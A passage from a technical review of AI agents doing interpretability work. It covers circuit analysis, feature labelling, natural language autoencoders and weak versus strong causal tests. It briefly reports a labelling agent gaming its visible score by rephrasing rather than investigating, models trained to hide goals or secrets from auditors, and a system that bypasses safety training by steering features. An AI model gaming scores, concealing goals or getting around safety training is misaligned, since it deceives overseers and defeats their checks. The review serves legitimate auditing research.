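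For the three stronger models, then, the first idea was rarely a wild guess. But the sample is small, and the rater could see the true roles. The rating also doesn't measure whether an agent considered alternatives. HYVE proposes one hypothesis at a time, so an agent could score 2 on every component without thinking of a second explanation.

For each of the 163 components, Khan and colleagues also recorded whether HYVE's tests supported its first, second or third hypothesis, or none of them. They show the shares in a bar chart and discuss only the ranking in the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a supported hypothesis most reliably, GPT-5.4 did so least often among the three proprietary models, and Qwen left many components unresolved.

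A high rate of first-attempt success is hard to interpret because the agent itself decides whether a test supports its hypothesis. A careful observer would have a high rate, but so would an agent whose tests are too easy to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, yet its descriptions scored only 0.58 out of 1.

A low rate can also mislead. GPT-5.4's code ran without error only 52% of the time, and many of its tests failed because of these errors. HYVE instructs the agent to prefer "refute" when a result is ambiguous. This guards against keeping a weakened hypothesis, but the agent may also abandon a good one because its code crashed.

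HYVE can abandon a hypothesis when a test contradicts it. In the Llama-3-8B case study, the network adds three numbers, A, B and C. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw that head L16H1 (head 1 in layer 16) attends mainly to C and proposed that it is a primary route carrying C to the final token. Ablating the head should then have lowered accuracy sharply, but accuracy did not drop, so the agent rejected the hypothesis. It next proposed that L16H1 is a backup that matters only when two other heads, L15H3 and L15H31, are missing. When it ablated all three together, accuracy fell further. This matches the human measurements, in which ablating L16H1 lowers accuracy from 41% to 12% when the other two heads are suppressed.

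The second hypothesis keeps the idea that the head carries C and adds a reason why the first test failed. An agent fixated on an idea might defend it in much the same way. This revision is legitimate because it predicted the result of a further experiment that could have contradicted it, and the agent ran that experiment.

### When several hypotheses fit

Several hypotheses can fit the same evidence. In the AgenticInterpBench model that computes the running fraction of x's, the first MLP layer marks each x, and a head called L1H2 turns these marks into the fraction. HYVE described L1H2 as attending more to the x's than to other tokens. According to the answer key, L1H2 attends equally to all positions so far and averages the marks.

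Suppose k of the first t tokens are x's, and the mark is 1 for an x and 0 for anything else. Leaving aside the special token at the start of the text, equal attention produces

k / t.

If the head gave each x w times as much attention as any other token, it would produce

wk / (wk + t − k).

After the sequence c, x, a, equal attention gives 1/3, and the second formula with w = 3 gives 3/5. Both values rise with the share of x's, so an agent that observes only that the head's output grows with the number of x's cannot distinguish the two accounts.

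HYVE planned to test L1H2 by replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the effect varied with the running fraction. Both accounts predict that it would. The attention weights would distinguish them, because equal attention puts 1/3 on each of the three tokens, while the alternative puts 3/5 on the x and 1/5 on each of the others. But an agent has a reason to check the weights for this difference only if it has thought of both accounts.

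The same problem arises when an agent explains a model's behaviour without looking at its components. Anthropic built a pipeline called CHIVE, which pairs behaviours with proposed explanations and with edited inputs that can test them. The true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown, so CHIVE evaluates an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do on the edited inputs. One explanation is that misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. But that result may also fit another explanation, that the original code resembled a familiar snippet and any edit might break the resemblance. Editing another part of the code while leaving the names alone would help to distinguish the two explanations.

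### Why a whole model leaves more room for fixation

HYVE starts with a component that earlier work has tied to the task and examples of the task's inputs and outputs, so it only has to work out what the component contributes to a known behaviour. An auditor has to find out what the behaviour is, and it may appear only for certain users or topics. An early hypothesis therefore also determines which conversations the auditor starts, and a wrong one can keep the auditor from ever seeing the behaviour.

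The two scaffolds also handle a failing hypothesis differently. HYVE must return a verdict on each hypothesis, and its limit of three applies to each component separately, so failed attempts on one component do not use up the attempts for another. AuditBench's agent has a single token budget for the whole audit, so every probe of a wrong hypothesis leaves fewer tokens for probes that might find the right one.

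An auditor's hypotheses are also harder to refute. After KTO training, the AuditBench targets confessed on only about 1% to 2% of held-out prompts, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. If the same rates applied when an agent asks directly about a behaviour it suspects, a target with the behaviour would deny it at least 98% of the time, and a target without it would nearly always deny it. A denial would then be at most about 1.02 times as likely when the suspicion is false as when it is true, so an agent could hear many denials and still have little reason to drop the suspicion. In circuit analysis, if a hypothesis predicts that an ablation will destroy the network's accuracy and the accuracy doesn't change, that is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

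These differences make fixation more likely in an audit, but no experiment has compared the two tasks with the same underlying model and the same measure. Circuit analysis also has its own risk. HYVE's prompt for each new component includes the components it has already validated, so if it has misread an early head, it may interpret later ones to fit the mistake. AgenticInterpBench gives little opportunity to observe this because its circuits are small.

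## Trusting feature labels and other tool descriptions

Sparse features usually come with labels that another language model wrote. An agent that sees a label such as "month names" has to trust that label unless it looks up the underlying texts. If the label is wrong, the agent's conclusion can be wrong even when every later step is sound. The best evidence on this comes from agents that explain single features or predict a model's behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on circuit analysis.

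### How a label is made

Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, is a widely used tool for labelling features. It runs a large body of text through the model and its SAE and records where each feature is active and how strongly. It then shows a language model some of the texts that activate a feature and asks what pattern they share. The answer becomes the label, which Delphi scores in two ways. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and some sentences and predicts which sentences activate the feature. In fuzzing, a language model reads the label and a text with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

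Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand in a project for SPAR, an AI alignment mentoring programme. Their examples show how each step can mislead.

A feature's label can be wrong because of the texts used to write it. Automated pipelines rely on the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and these often seem to fit a single pattern. But more than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker, and the texts behind them are much more varied. A label based on the top examples can therefore be too narrow. It can also be too broad, because the examples don't show what the feature ignores. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", but sentences about music videos showed that it responds to recorded evidence. Human researchers have made the same mistake with BERT, an older language model in which a single neuron seemed to represent different concepts in different datasets.

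The labelling model can also misread good examples. Delphi's label for one feature named the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. Another feature is active on tokens that end in "u", but its label was "short substrings". Current language models are bad at finding spelling patterns in a handful of examples.

Some features matter mainly for what they make the model write next, but Delphi doesn't use information about which tokens a feature promotes. For example, a feature might be active on the last "to" in "John gave a drink to" and raise the score of every name. A labeller given only the activating texts would probably call it "the preposition 'to'". That label describes when the feature is active, but an agent tracing how the network chooses "Mary" as the next word would probably dismiss the feature as grammar.

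Scoring doesn't catch this error, because detection and fuzzing test only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. For a feature that predicts words related to applications, a human-written label describing this effect scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the preceding text, scored 85.5%.

### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared Delphi's label for each with one written by a human. Each label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be short, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 labels failed at least one of these criteria.

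| Type of failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature seems to act on the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Correct but unclear or too long | 3 |

The three unclear labels would probably do an agent little harm. One of them is an 89-word list of weekday markers and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would be enough. Without these three labels, the failure rate is 32%. With or without them, the rate depends on two researchers' judgement of one layer of one model. The labels also came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not a strong model by current standards.

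The two researchers then built an agent, also on Claude Haiku 4.5, to avoid these failures. It could look at weaker activations, see which tokens a feature promotes, and write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature. It could also steer the model by turning a feature up or down while the model writes and watching how the text changes. Human interpretability researchers labelled the same features using Neuronpedia, a public website with data on SAE features, and could also test prompts and steer. The mean scores over 27 features are below, including the embedding score, a third automatic measure of label quality.

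| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The summary at the top of the post makes the humans look worse than this because it compares their detection score of 58% with the averages of the other two.

The extra tools did not raise the agent's scores. The agent produced better labels for some features where Delphi had failed, including the one about television. But it could see its score as it worked, and it often tried to raise the score instead of studying the feature. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain about 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, the tool meant for features that act on the output, because steering results don't improve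 detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through, then replaced it with a worse one.

The human scores are harder to interpret. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, though they call their evidence for this weak. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi score about the same, but not why the experts score so far below both. The researchers' other explanation, that the scoring model handles careful qualifications poorly, seems better. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. However, the experts wrote their labels to satisfy the five criteria, so the claim that their labels are actually better has no independent support. An agent that relies on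 labels therefore can't assume that a high-scoring label describes what the feature does in a circuit.

### Five labels in a row

An agent that reads an attribution graph depends on several feature labels at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from a "replacement model", in which more interpretable transcoders replace the MLP layers. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an agent might follow a path through five features, labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and report that the network first recalls the state and then its capital. If the "Texas" feature actually responds to any Southern state, the graph gives much weaker support for that account.

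Suppose that each label is right 62% of the time, as in the sample of 50, and that errors are independent. The probability that all five labels on a path are right is

0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09.

The 62% is a rough estimate. With only 50 labels, sampling error alone gives a range of about 48% to 74%, which puts the result between 3% and 22%. If the three unclear labels count as right, the result is 15%. The sample also came from an SAE, and the labels in a transcoder graph may be better or worse. A label can also fail the five criteria and still be good enough for the question at hand.

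The assumption that label errors are independent is just as doubtful, since one model usually writes all the labels from the same kind of evidence. If that model tends to miss effects on the output, for example, its errors will probably be concentrated at the end of the path, where features promote the answer. When errors cluster, more paths contain none, so the chance that all five labels are correct rises, to at most 62% if they are always right or wrong together. But clustered errors may also be harder to notice, because the wrong labels can be consistent with one another.

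*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a pipeline in which such agreement could arise. GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five activating texts and the tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses. Those tokens should help with features that act on the output. The model also receives the prompt that the graph explains. It is instructed to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity, but also to include a specific name that recurs in even a minority of the texts. For a feature that responds to Southern states, a prompt about Dallas and a few texts about Texas could both push the label towards "Texas".

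GPT-5 mini then sorts the labels into groups of related features. One of the two quality scores tests whether a model can match a group's description to the label of one of its members. The pipeline's groups scored 80.8% on this test, compared with 66.6% for human annotators' groups of roughly similar size, but wrong labels could also score well if they were consistent. On the other score, which uses texts that activate the features, the pipeline and the humans both got about 82%.

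But an agent doesn't always need every label to be right. Patel and colleagues' pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, the state or country, in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which is causal evidence that they matter. Several features often represent the same step, so a group can still be right when a few of its labels are wrong. These prompts are an easy case, because the researchers knew which step to look for. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

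Other pipelines try to make the labels more informative. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes separately what drives a group of features and what the group contributes to the output. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, object that existing methods often label features from a corpus without validating the labels by intervention. Their method runs new prompts related to the original one and groups features by how they respond.

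### Circuit Oracle

Circuit Oracle goes beyond labelling and answers researchers' questions about a model, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" A team of agents looks for the answer by moving from feature to feature through the attribution graph. The system needs no extra training. For each kind of task, it gets written instructions and suitable tools, such as one for steering transcoder features.

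*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on three tasks: detecting spurious features in the circuits of probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations), extracting secrets from models trained to conceal them, and getting past a model's safety training by intervening on its features. On all three, the system matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the graph.

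This is encouraging, but a comparison between whole systems can't show how many failures came from wrong labels. Wrong labels also matter less in two of the tasks. One good label may be enough to reveal a secret, and if steering a feature doesn't have the effect its label suggests, the agent can try another. An agent that has to explain a whole path gets no such signal when one label in the middle is wrong.

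### Descriptions written on the spot

Some newer tools write a description of each activation instead of looking up a stored label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, whether or not the paragraphs are true.

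Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stays roughly flat as training continues. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Most false claims are, like this one, related to the text's topic. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at several token positions are more often true. The researchers also deleted single claims to see whether the rebuilt activation got worse. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify any one claim.

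All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. They don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what the model is thinking, which an investigator is more likely to want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes instead of trusting individual claims, and corroborated their own case studies with other methods.

### Do the descriptions help an agent predict anything?

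CHIVE, the pipeline that tests explanations of a model's behaviour by editing its prompts, can be used to measure how useful such descriptions are. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a transcript and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. The answers were known because CHIVE had already run the edits. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. In one true claim, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut a coding error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

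Some agents could also call a tool that reads the model's activations up to five times. The tools were an NLA, an SAE with labels from Neuronpedia, and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The results below are AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the probability that the agent rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

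| Tool | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| SAE with labels | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and Gemini did clearly worse with the NLA and the SAE. The result was the same for a second target model, and giving the agents more calls or better prompts didn't change it.

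The agents used what they read in the NLA's output. On the coding error, the agent read that the model was probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped it see that the parameter names had caused the error. But in other cases the output misled the agent or left out the cause, which offset such gains. Karvonen and colleagues looked for NLA outputs that explicitly attributed the behaviour to the edited part of the prompt, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed.

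In one case, the NLA's descriptions misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions of these tokens kept mentioning famous streamers. Because xqc is one, the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame, and it lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions fitted the theme and recurred, the two signs of reliability that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for. Those signs may help an agent judge what an activation represents, but they don't show what caused the behaviour.

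The agents also seem to have inferred too much from what tool descriptions left out. When the NLA changed Claude Opus 4.8's answer, the change was usually towards "this edit will have no effect". The model's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. In one case, the NLA's output contained nothing relevant about the word that triggered the behaviour, and the agent inferred that changing the word wouldn't matter. An auditor could make a similar mistake by clearing an AuditBench model because the SAE's noisy feature list shows nothing suspicious.

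NLAs have done better elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an agent that audits whole models, and it helped the agent explain the behaviour of a model with an implanted hidden goal, while SAEs did not reliably help. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference in NLA results to the kind of behaviour being explained. Training a model to have a hidden goal tends to leave concepts in its activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an agent can succeed by spotting them. An ordinary behaviour is usually caused by some part of the prompt, which the agent can already see. Circuit analysis mostly deals with ordinary behaviours, so the negative result is probably the better guide.

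It still has limits. The agents could only read activations, because editing the prompt or patching the network would in effect have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Agents in circuit analysis are usually free to edit and patch. Most of the behaviours were also simple. Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools can provide evidence about internal states, but they advise treating causal claims based on the outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

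Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, doubt that this adds much when the task is to explain a specific behaviour. They took four case studies from that paper, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. In every case, the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have made the guessing easier.

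## Treating correlation as causation

An agent can read a component's activations correctly and still be wrong about what the component does. Suppose the logit lens ranks "Mary" first for a head's output. The head may have supplied the name, or it may only be repeating an answer that earlier heads produced. An agent that credits the head with the answer on this evidence alone is treating correlation as causation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes such mistakes using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims. Reading information from an activation establishes an association, which doesn't show what would happen if the activation were changed.

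### Information that the network doesn't use

Researchers often check what an activation contains by training a probe to predict a property from it. High accuracy shows only that the probe can predict the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use the information. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency when the property is its part of speech.

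*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching gave different results in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) suggests that many of the SAE features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's behaviour.

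Later components can also erase information before it reaches the output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer transformer in which six heads in layer 2 remove about 91% of what head L0H2 wrote in layer 0. Direct logit attribution, which applies the unembedding matrix to a single component's output, doesn't account for this removal. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it gave L0H2 a score favouring "bottom" over "top". L0H2 got the same score when the experimenters ran it on unrelated text, so it can't have computed the answer from the prompt. The scores of four other high-ranking heads changed sharply under the same test.

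The logit lens has a related limit. It can't measure a component's indirect effect, meaning its influence through later layers (Sharkey et al.). It can measure direct effects accurately. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its lens results against path patching and found that they differed only in magnitude. *reward-lens* (2026) instead compared attribution scores with the total effect of patching in reward models, which score answers rather than write them. In one model, the late MLP layers with the highest attribution had almost no patching effect, and the rank correlation across 64 components averaged −0.26. That figure is rough, because it comes from one pair of answers per category. The two papers' results are compatible, since a component can push directly towards an answer that the network would have given without it.

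### Backup heads

Ablation can miss a component that contributes to a network's answer, because the network may have another route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. The model still succeeds when either circuit is removed alone, so an agent that ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, and that methods based on ablation probably miss more components than researchers expect.

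GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the damaged network and identified the backup name movers, the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the answer. In the intact network, these heads behave differently from one another. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. An agent that observed only the intact network would probably assign them several different roles and miss their shared role as backups.

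Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a somewhat larger drop on the same circuit, 0.28 from a starting margin of 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if an agent measures heads only one at a time in the intact network. Their method therefore measures each head u twice and ranks heads by the difference:

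growth(u) = effect of ablating u with the main heads removed − effect of ablating u with them in place.

This ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best attribution method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the ranking's AUROC dropped to about 0.40. An agent therefore has to know the main heads before it can find their backups.

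The word "backup" suggests a head that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They varied the strength λ of a main component's signal, where 1 is the intact signal, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, a later unit's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

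E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose a unit's contribution is own + γs, where s is the strength of a signal, with hypothetical values of own = 1 and γ = −2. The unit contributes −1 in the intact network, where s = 1, and +1 when the signal is removed. An agent with only these two measurements might report that the unit switched on, though it followed the same linear rule throughout. A test at half strength could distinguish the two explanations, because the linear rule predicts a contribution of 0, while a switch might still give −1.

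In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, all with a negative γ. Ten heads in one small model are limited evidence, but units in four larger models behaved similarly on a task about true and false statements. An agent can safely write that a head compensates when the name movers are missing, but it needs measurements at intermediate strengths to claim that the head was inactive before that.

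### Ten components that add three numbers

Khan and colleagues' case study on Llama-3-8B contains both backup heads and components that only seem to produce the answer. It uses 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model answers all of them correctly, so its accuracy starts at 100%. Khan and colleagues kept four components whose outputs look like the answer but whose removal does little or no harm, to see whether an agent would notice.

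| Component | Observation at the last token | Accuracy after removal | Role according to Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | 97.9% of attention on A | 19.2% | Main carrier of A |
| L15H13 | 87.8% of attention on B | 37.4% | Main carrier of B |
| L15H3 | 84.3% of attention on C | 74.7% | Main carrier of C |
| L15H31 | 50.5% of attention on C | 98.0% | Backup carrier of C |
| L16H1 | 51.6% of attention on C | No drop | Second backup carrier of C |
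| MLP 20 | Answer in lens top 5 on 5.1% of prompts | 73.7% | Builds an intermediate arithmetic feature |
| MLP 29 | Answer in lens top 5 on 39.4% | 100% | Redundant |
| MLP 31 | Answer in lens top 5 on 56.6% | 99.0% | Redundant |
| L26H3 | Answer in lens top 3 on 39.4% | 100% | Redundant |
| L28H18 | Answer in lens top 3 on 45.5% | 100% | Redundant |

The accuracy entry for L16H1 comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6's own test.

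For the main attention heads that carry A, B and C, the attention patterns suggest the right roles, and ablation confirms them. The clearest result is for L16H21. When Khan and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output from a prompt with a different A, the model gave that prompt's answer 98% of the time.

L15H31 also attends to the right number, but it is a backup head like L16H1, and removing it alone lowers accuracy by only 2 percentage points. When L15H3 is suppressed, removing L15H31 lowers accuracy by 33 points, from 74.7% to 41.4%. An agent that stopped after the first test would wrongly dismiss the head.

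The logit lens ranks the late MLP layers in the wrong order of importance. MLP 20 rarely has the correct answer among its top five tokens, yet removing it reduces the model's accuracy by about a quarter. MLP 31 has the strongest answer signal of the three layers, but the model barely needs it. A simple control, checking the scores of other relevant numbers, would have raised doubts about MLP 31. The layer adds 15.67 to the correct answer's score on average, but it also adds between 14.96 and 15.07 to the scores of A, B and C. An agent that looked only at the correct answer would miss that the layer raises these other scores almost as much.

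*All for One* had already found that the two late heads, L26H3 and L28H18, were the only heads whose lens readings consistently gave the right answer. But they attended mostly to the special token at the start of the text, which gave the human researchers no further insight. That token comes before the numbers, so its vector can't contain anything about them, and the heads must get the answer from somewhere else. In the same study, the answer became clearly readable at the last token around layer 24, so the heads in layers 26 and 28 may be copying a result that is already there.

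A component described as redundant here can still have an effect. Patching MLP 29 shifts the scores towards the wrong answer, but never enough to change the prediction, so the shift doesn't show up in accuracy. Khan and colleagues also ablated MLP 29 and MLP 31 one at a time, so these layers may matter when other components are missing, as L16H1 does.

### Gemini's errors

Three people rated each agent's description of every component, and the majority decided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 8 correct, 2 partly correct and none wrong. GPT-5.4 had 6 correct, 3 partly correct and 1 wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1 correct, 2 partly correct and 7 wrong. Ten components from a single circuit are too few to rank the models in general, but Gemini did much worse than the other two here.

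Khan and colleagues report that Gemini often treated positional or logit-lens signals as causal. With the logit lens, the mistake is to infer that a component helps produce the answer because its output points towards the answer. A head that only copies an answer that has already been computed would give the same reading. Removing the head should lower accuracy if the network needs it, but not if it is only copying.

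This can't explain all of Gemini's errors, because only four of the ten components are redundant. At least three of its seven wrong descriptions therefore concern components that do carry numbers or build arithmetic features. An agent can correctly identify that such a component matters and still misdescribe its role. HYVE requires at least one causal intervention for every hypothesis, but an agent may choose an intervention that doesn't test its claim, or may give the lens more weight than the intervention's result.

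Gemini's failure is surprising because it had the best description score on AgenticInterpBench, 0.59 out of 1. The benchmark may reward agents for assuming that every listed component matters, a habit that fails on Llama. The benchmark's networks were trained with a penalty on contributions from outside the circuit, so the assumption is usually safe there. HYVE's published prompt even includes the statement that the listed components "have been identified as causally relevant to the task". If Khan and colleagues kept that statement for the Llama study, it was misleading for four of the ten components. Claude and GPT-5.4 generally recognised the redundant late components anyway.

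### Claude Code without the fixed stages

Without HYVE's fixed stages, an agent may not intervene at all. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code on 31 benchmark tasks, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code carried out a causal intervention in only 15 tasks. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. In just over half of the tasks, it therefore had no causal evidence of its own for the roles it described.

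Claude Code's task descriptions were as accurate as HYVE's, but HYVE did better on role tags and component descriptions. HYVE's programs also ran without error more often, at 94% compared with 69% for Claude Code. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of interventions, and Khan and colleagues don't score the 15 tasks with interventions separately from the rest.

A correct task description doesn't justify a claim about the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. An agent that sees "12+30+5=" followed by 47 can tell that the network adds three numbers. But the network might add 12 and 30 at the position of the second number, store 42 there and add 5 later, or it might send all three numbers separately to the last token and add them there.

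*All for One* used an intervention on Llama-3-8B to distinguish between these accounts. In the first 15 layers, it replaced the activations at each position with averages that kept information about the token itself but removed information about the other numbers. After that, only the last token could read from the others, and only for two layers. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. The model can therefore do these sums without storing an intermediate result such as 42. Correct answers from the intact model could not have shown this, however many there were.

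An agent can run the right experiment and still misidentify the cause. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested scientific agents on biological systems whose true mechanism the experimenters knew but the agents didn't. The agents often reached the wrong diagnosis even when their own runs had already produced evidence that distinguished the competing causes.

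## Experiments that cannot refute the hypothesis

A confirmation-seeking intervention is a test whose expected result is nearly as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, so an agent learns almost nothing from running it. Suppose an agent believes that a head copies the name "Mary" to the output. It ablates the head, the model's accuracy falls, and the agent reports that the experiment supports its hypothesis. But accuracy would probably also have fallen if the head marked repeated names, carried a signal about position, or did anything else that the task requires.

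### How much a result should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change the agent's belief. For a hypothesis H and a result E, its odds form is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The odds of H after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

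Suppose an agent gives its hypothesis a probability of 0.5, and a true hypothesis would produce the expected result 90% of the time. In a weak test, a false hypothesis would produce that result 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and seeing the result raises the probability to only 0.53. In a strong test, a false hypothesis would produce it 20% of the time, so the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. If the expected result doesn't appear, the probability drops to 0.33 after the weak test and to 0.11 after the strong one.

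It would take 13 independent successes on the weak test to match one success on the strong test. Running the same ablation on more prompts doesn't produce independent successes, because if the task depends on the head for some other reason, accuracy will fall on the new prompts too.

An agent is most likely to neglect P(E | not H), which depends on which rival explanations are plausible. An agent that hasn't thought of any rivals can't estimate it, and HYVE's prompts don't encourage the agent to think of them. Khan and colleagues describe a validation plan as stating the result that would support or refute the hypothesis, but in their published prompt they ask only for "what should appear in the results if the hypothesis is correct". The agent then returns "support" if the results are consistent with the hypothesis and the effect goes in the predicted direction.

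Simple ablations are especially weak tests in AgenticInterpBench, where nearly every listed component matters for the task. Removing any of them should do some damage whatever its role, so the agent can't use that damage to determine which role is right.

### Plans that test the claim

HYVE's two-way swap is a much stronger test of the "is x" detector in the network that computes the running fraction of x's. On the sequence c, x, a, the intact network returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. If the first MLP layer marks x's, replacing its output at the x with its output for another letter should change the answers to 0, 0 and 0. Replacing its output at the c with its output for an x should change them to 1, 1 and 2/3.

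The second swap is more informative because damage to the layer could easily lower the count of x's but is unlikely to make the network count an x that isn't there. The agent measured effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means a complete shift to the other token's answer. The swaps would have given much the same results if the layer encoded the identity of every letter, but the agent had earlier observed that the layer's outputs for letters other than x were almost identical, which is evidence against that explanation.

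In the spam-word task, the agent hypothesized that the first MLP layer detects spam by gathering features from previous tokens. It planned to patch the layer at spam words, replace neuron 31's activation with its average, and look for a drop in performance. But performance should also drop if the layer checks each word separately, which is how it works according to the answer key, so neither intervention tests the claim about previous tokens.

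A better experiment would change the earlier words. In the task's example, the network labels "Hi" as not spam and both "offer" and "free" as spam. An agent could replace "offer" with a harmless word, record the layer's output at "free", and patch that output into the original sequence. The score for "free" should change if the layer gathers evidence from earlier words and stay the same if it checks each word separately.

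Some hypotheses are too vague for any experiment to refute. In a third task, the network multiplies each number by the length of the sequence, which the first MLP layer computes. The agent proposed that this layer "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of practically every MLP layer. It then planned to ablate the three most active neurons and test neuron 84 for a causal effect. The plan doesn't test even this vague claim, because a linear transformation could also depend on those neurons.

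Khan and colleagues scored the soundness of such plans from 0 to 2. A plan gets 2 if it directly tests the main prediction and separates the hypothesis from close alternatives, 1 if the test is relevant but indirect or incomplete, and 0 if it doesn't test the hypothesis. Their example of a sound plan is the "is x" plan. They rated the plan for L1H2, in the same network, as partial because it couldn't distinguish equal attention from extra attention to the x's.

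The table gives the mean soundness scores alongside the share of code executions that finished without an error.

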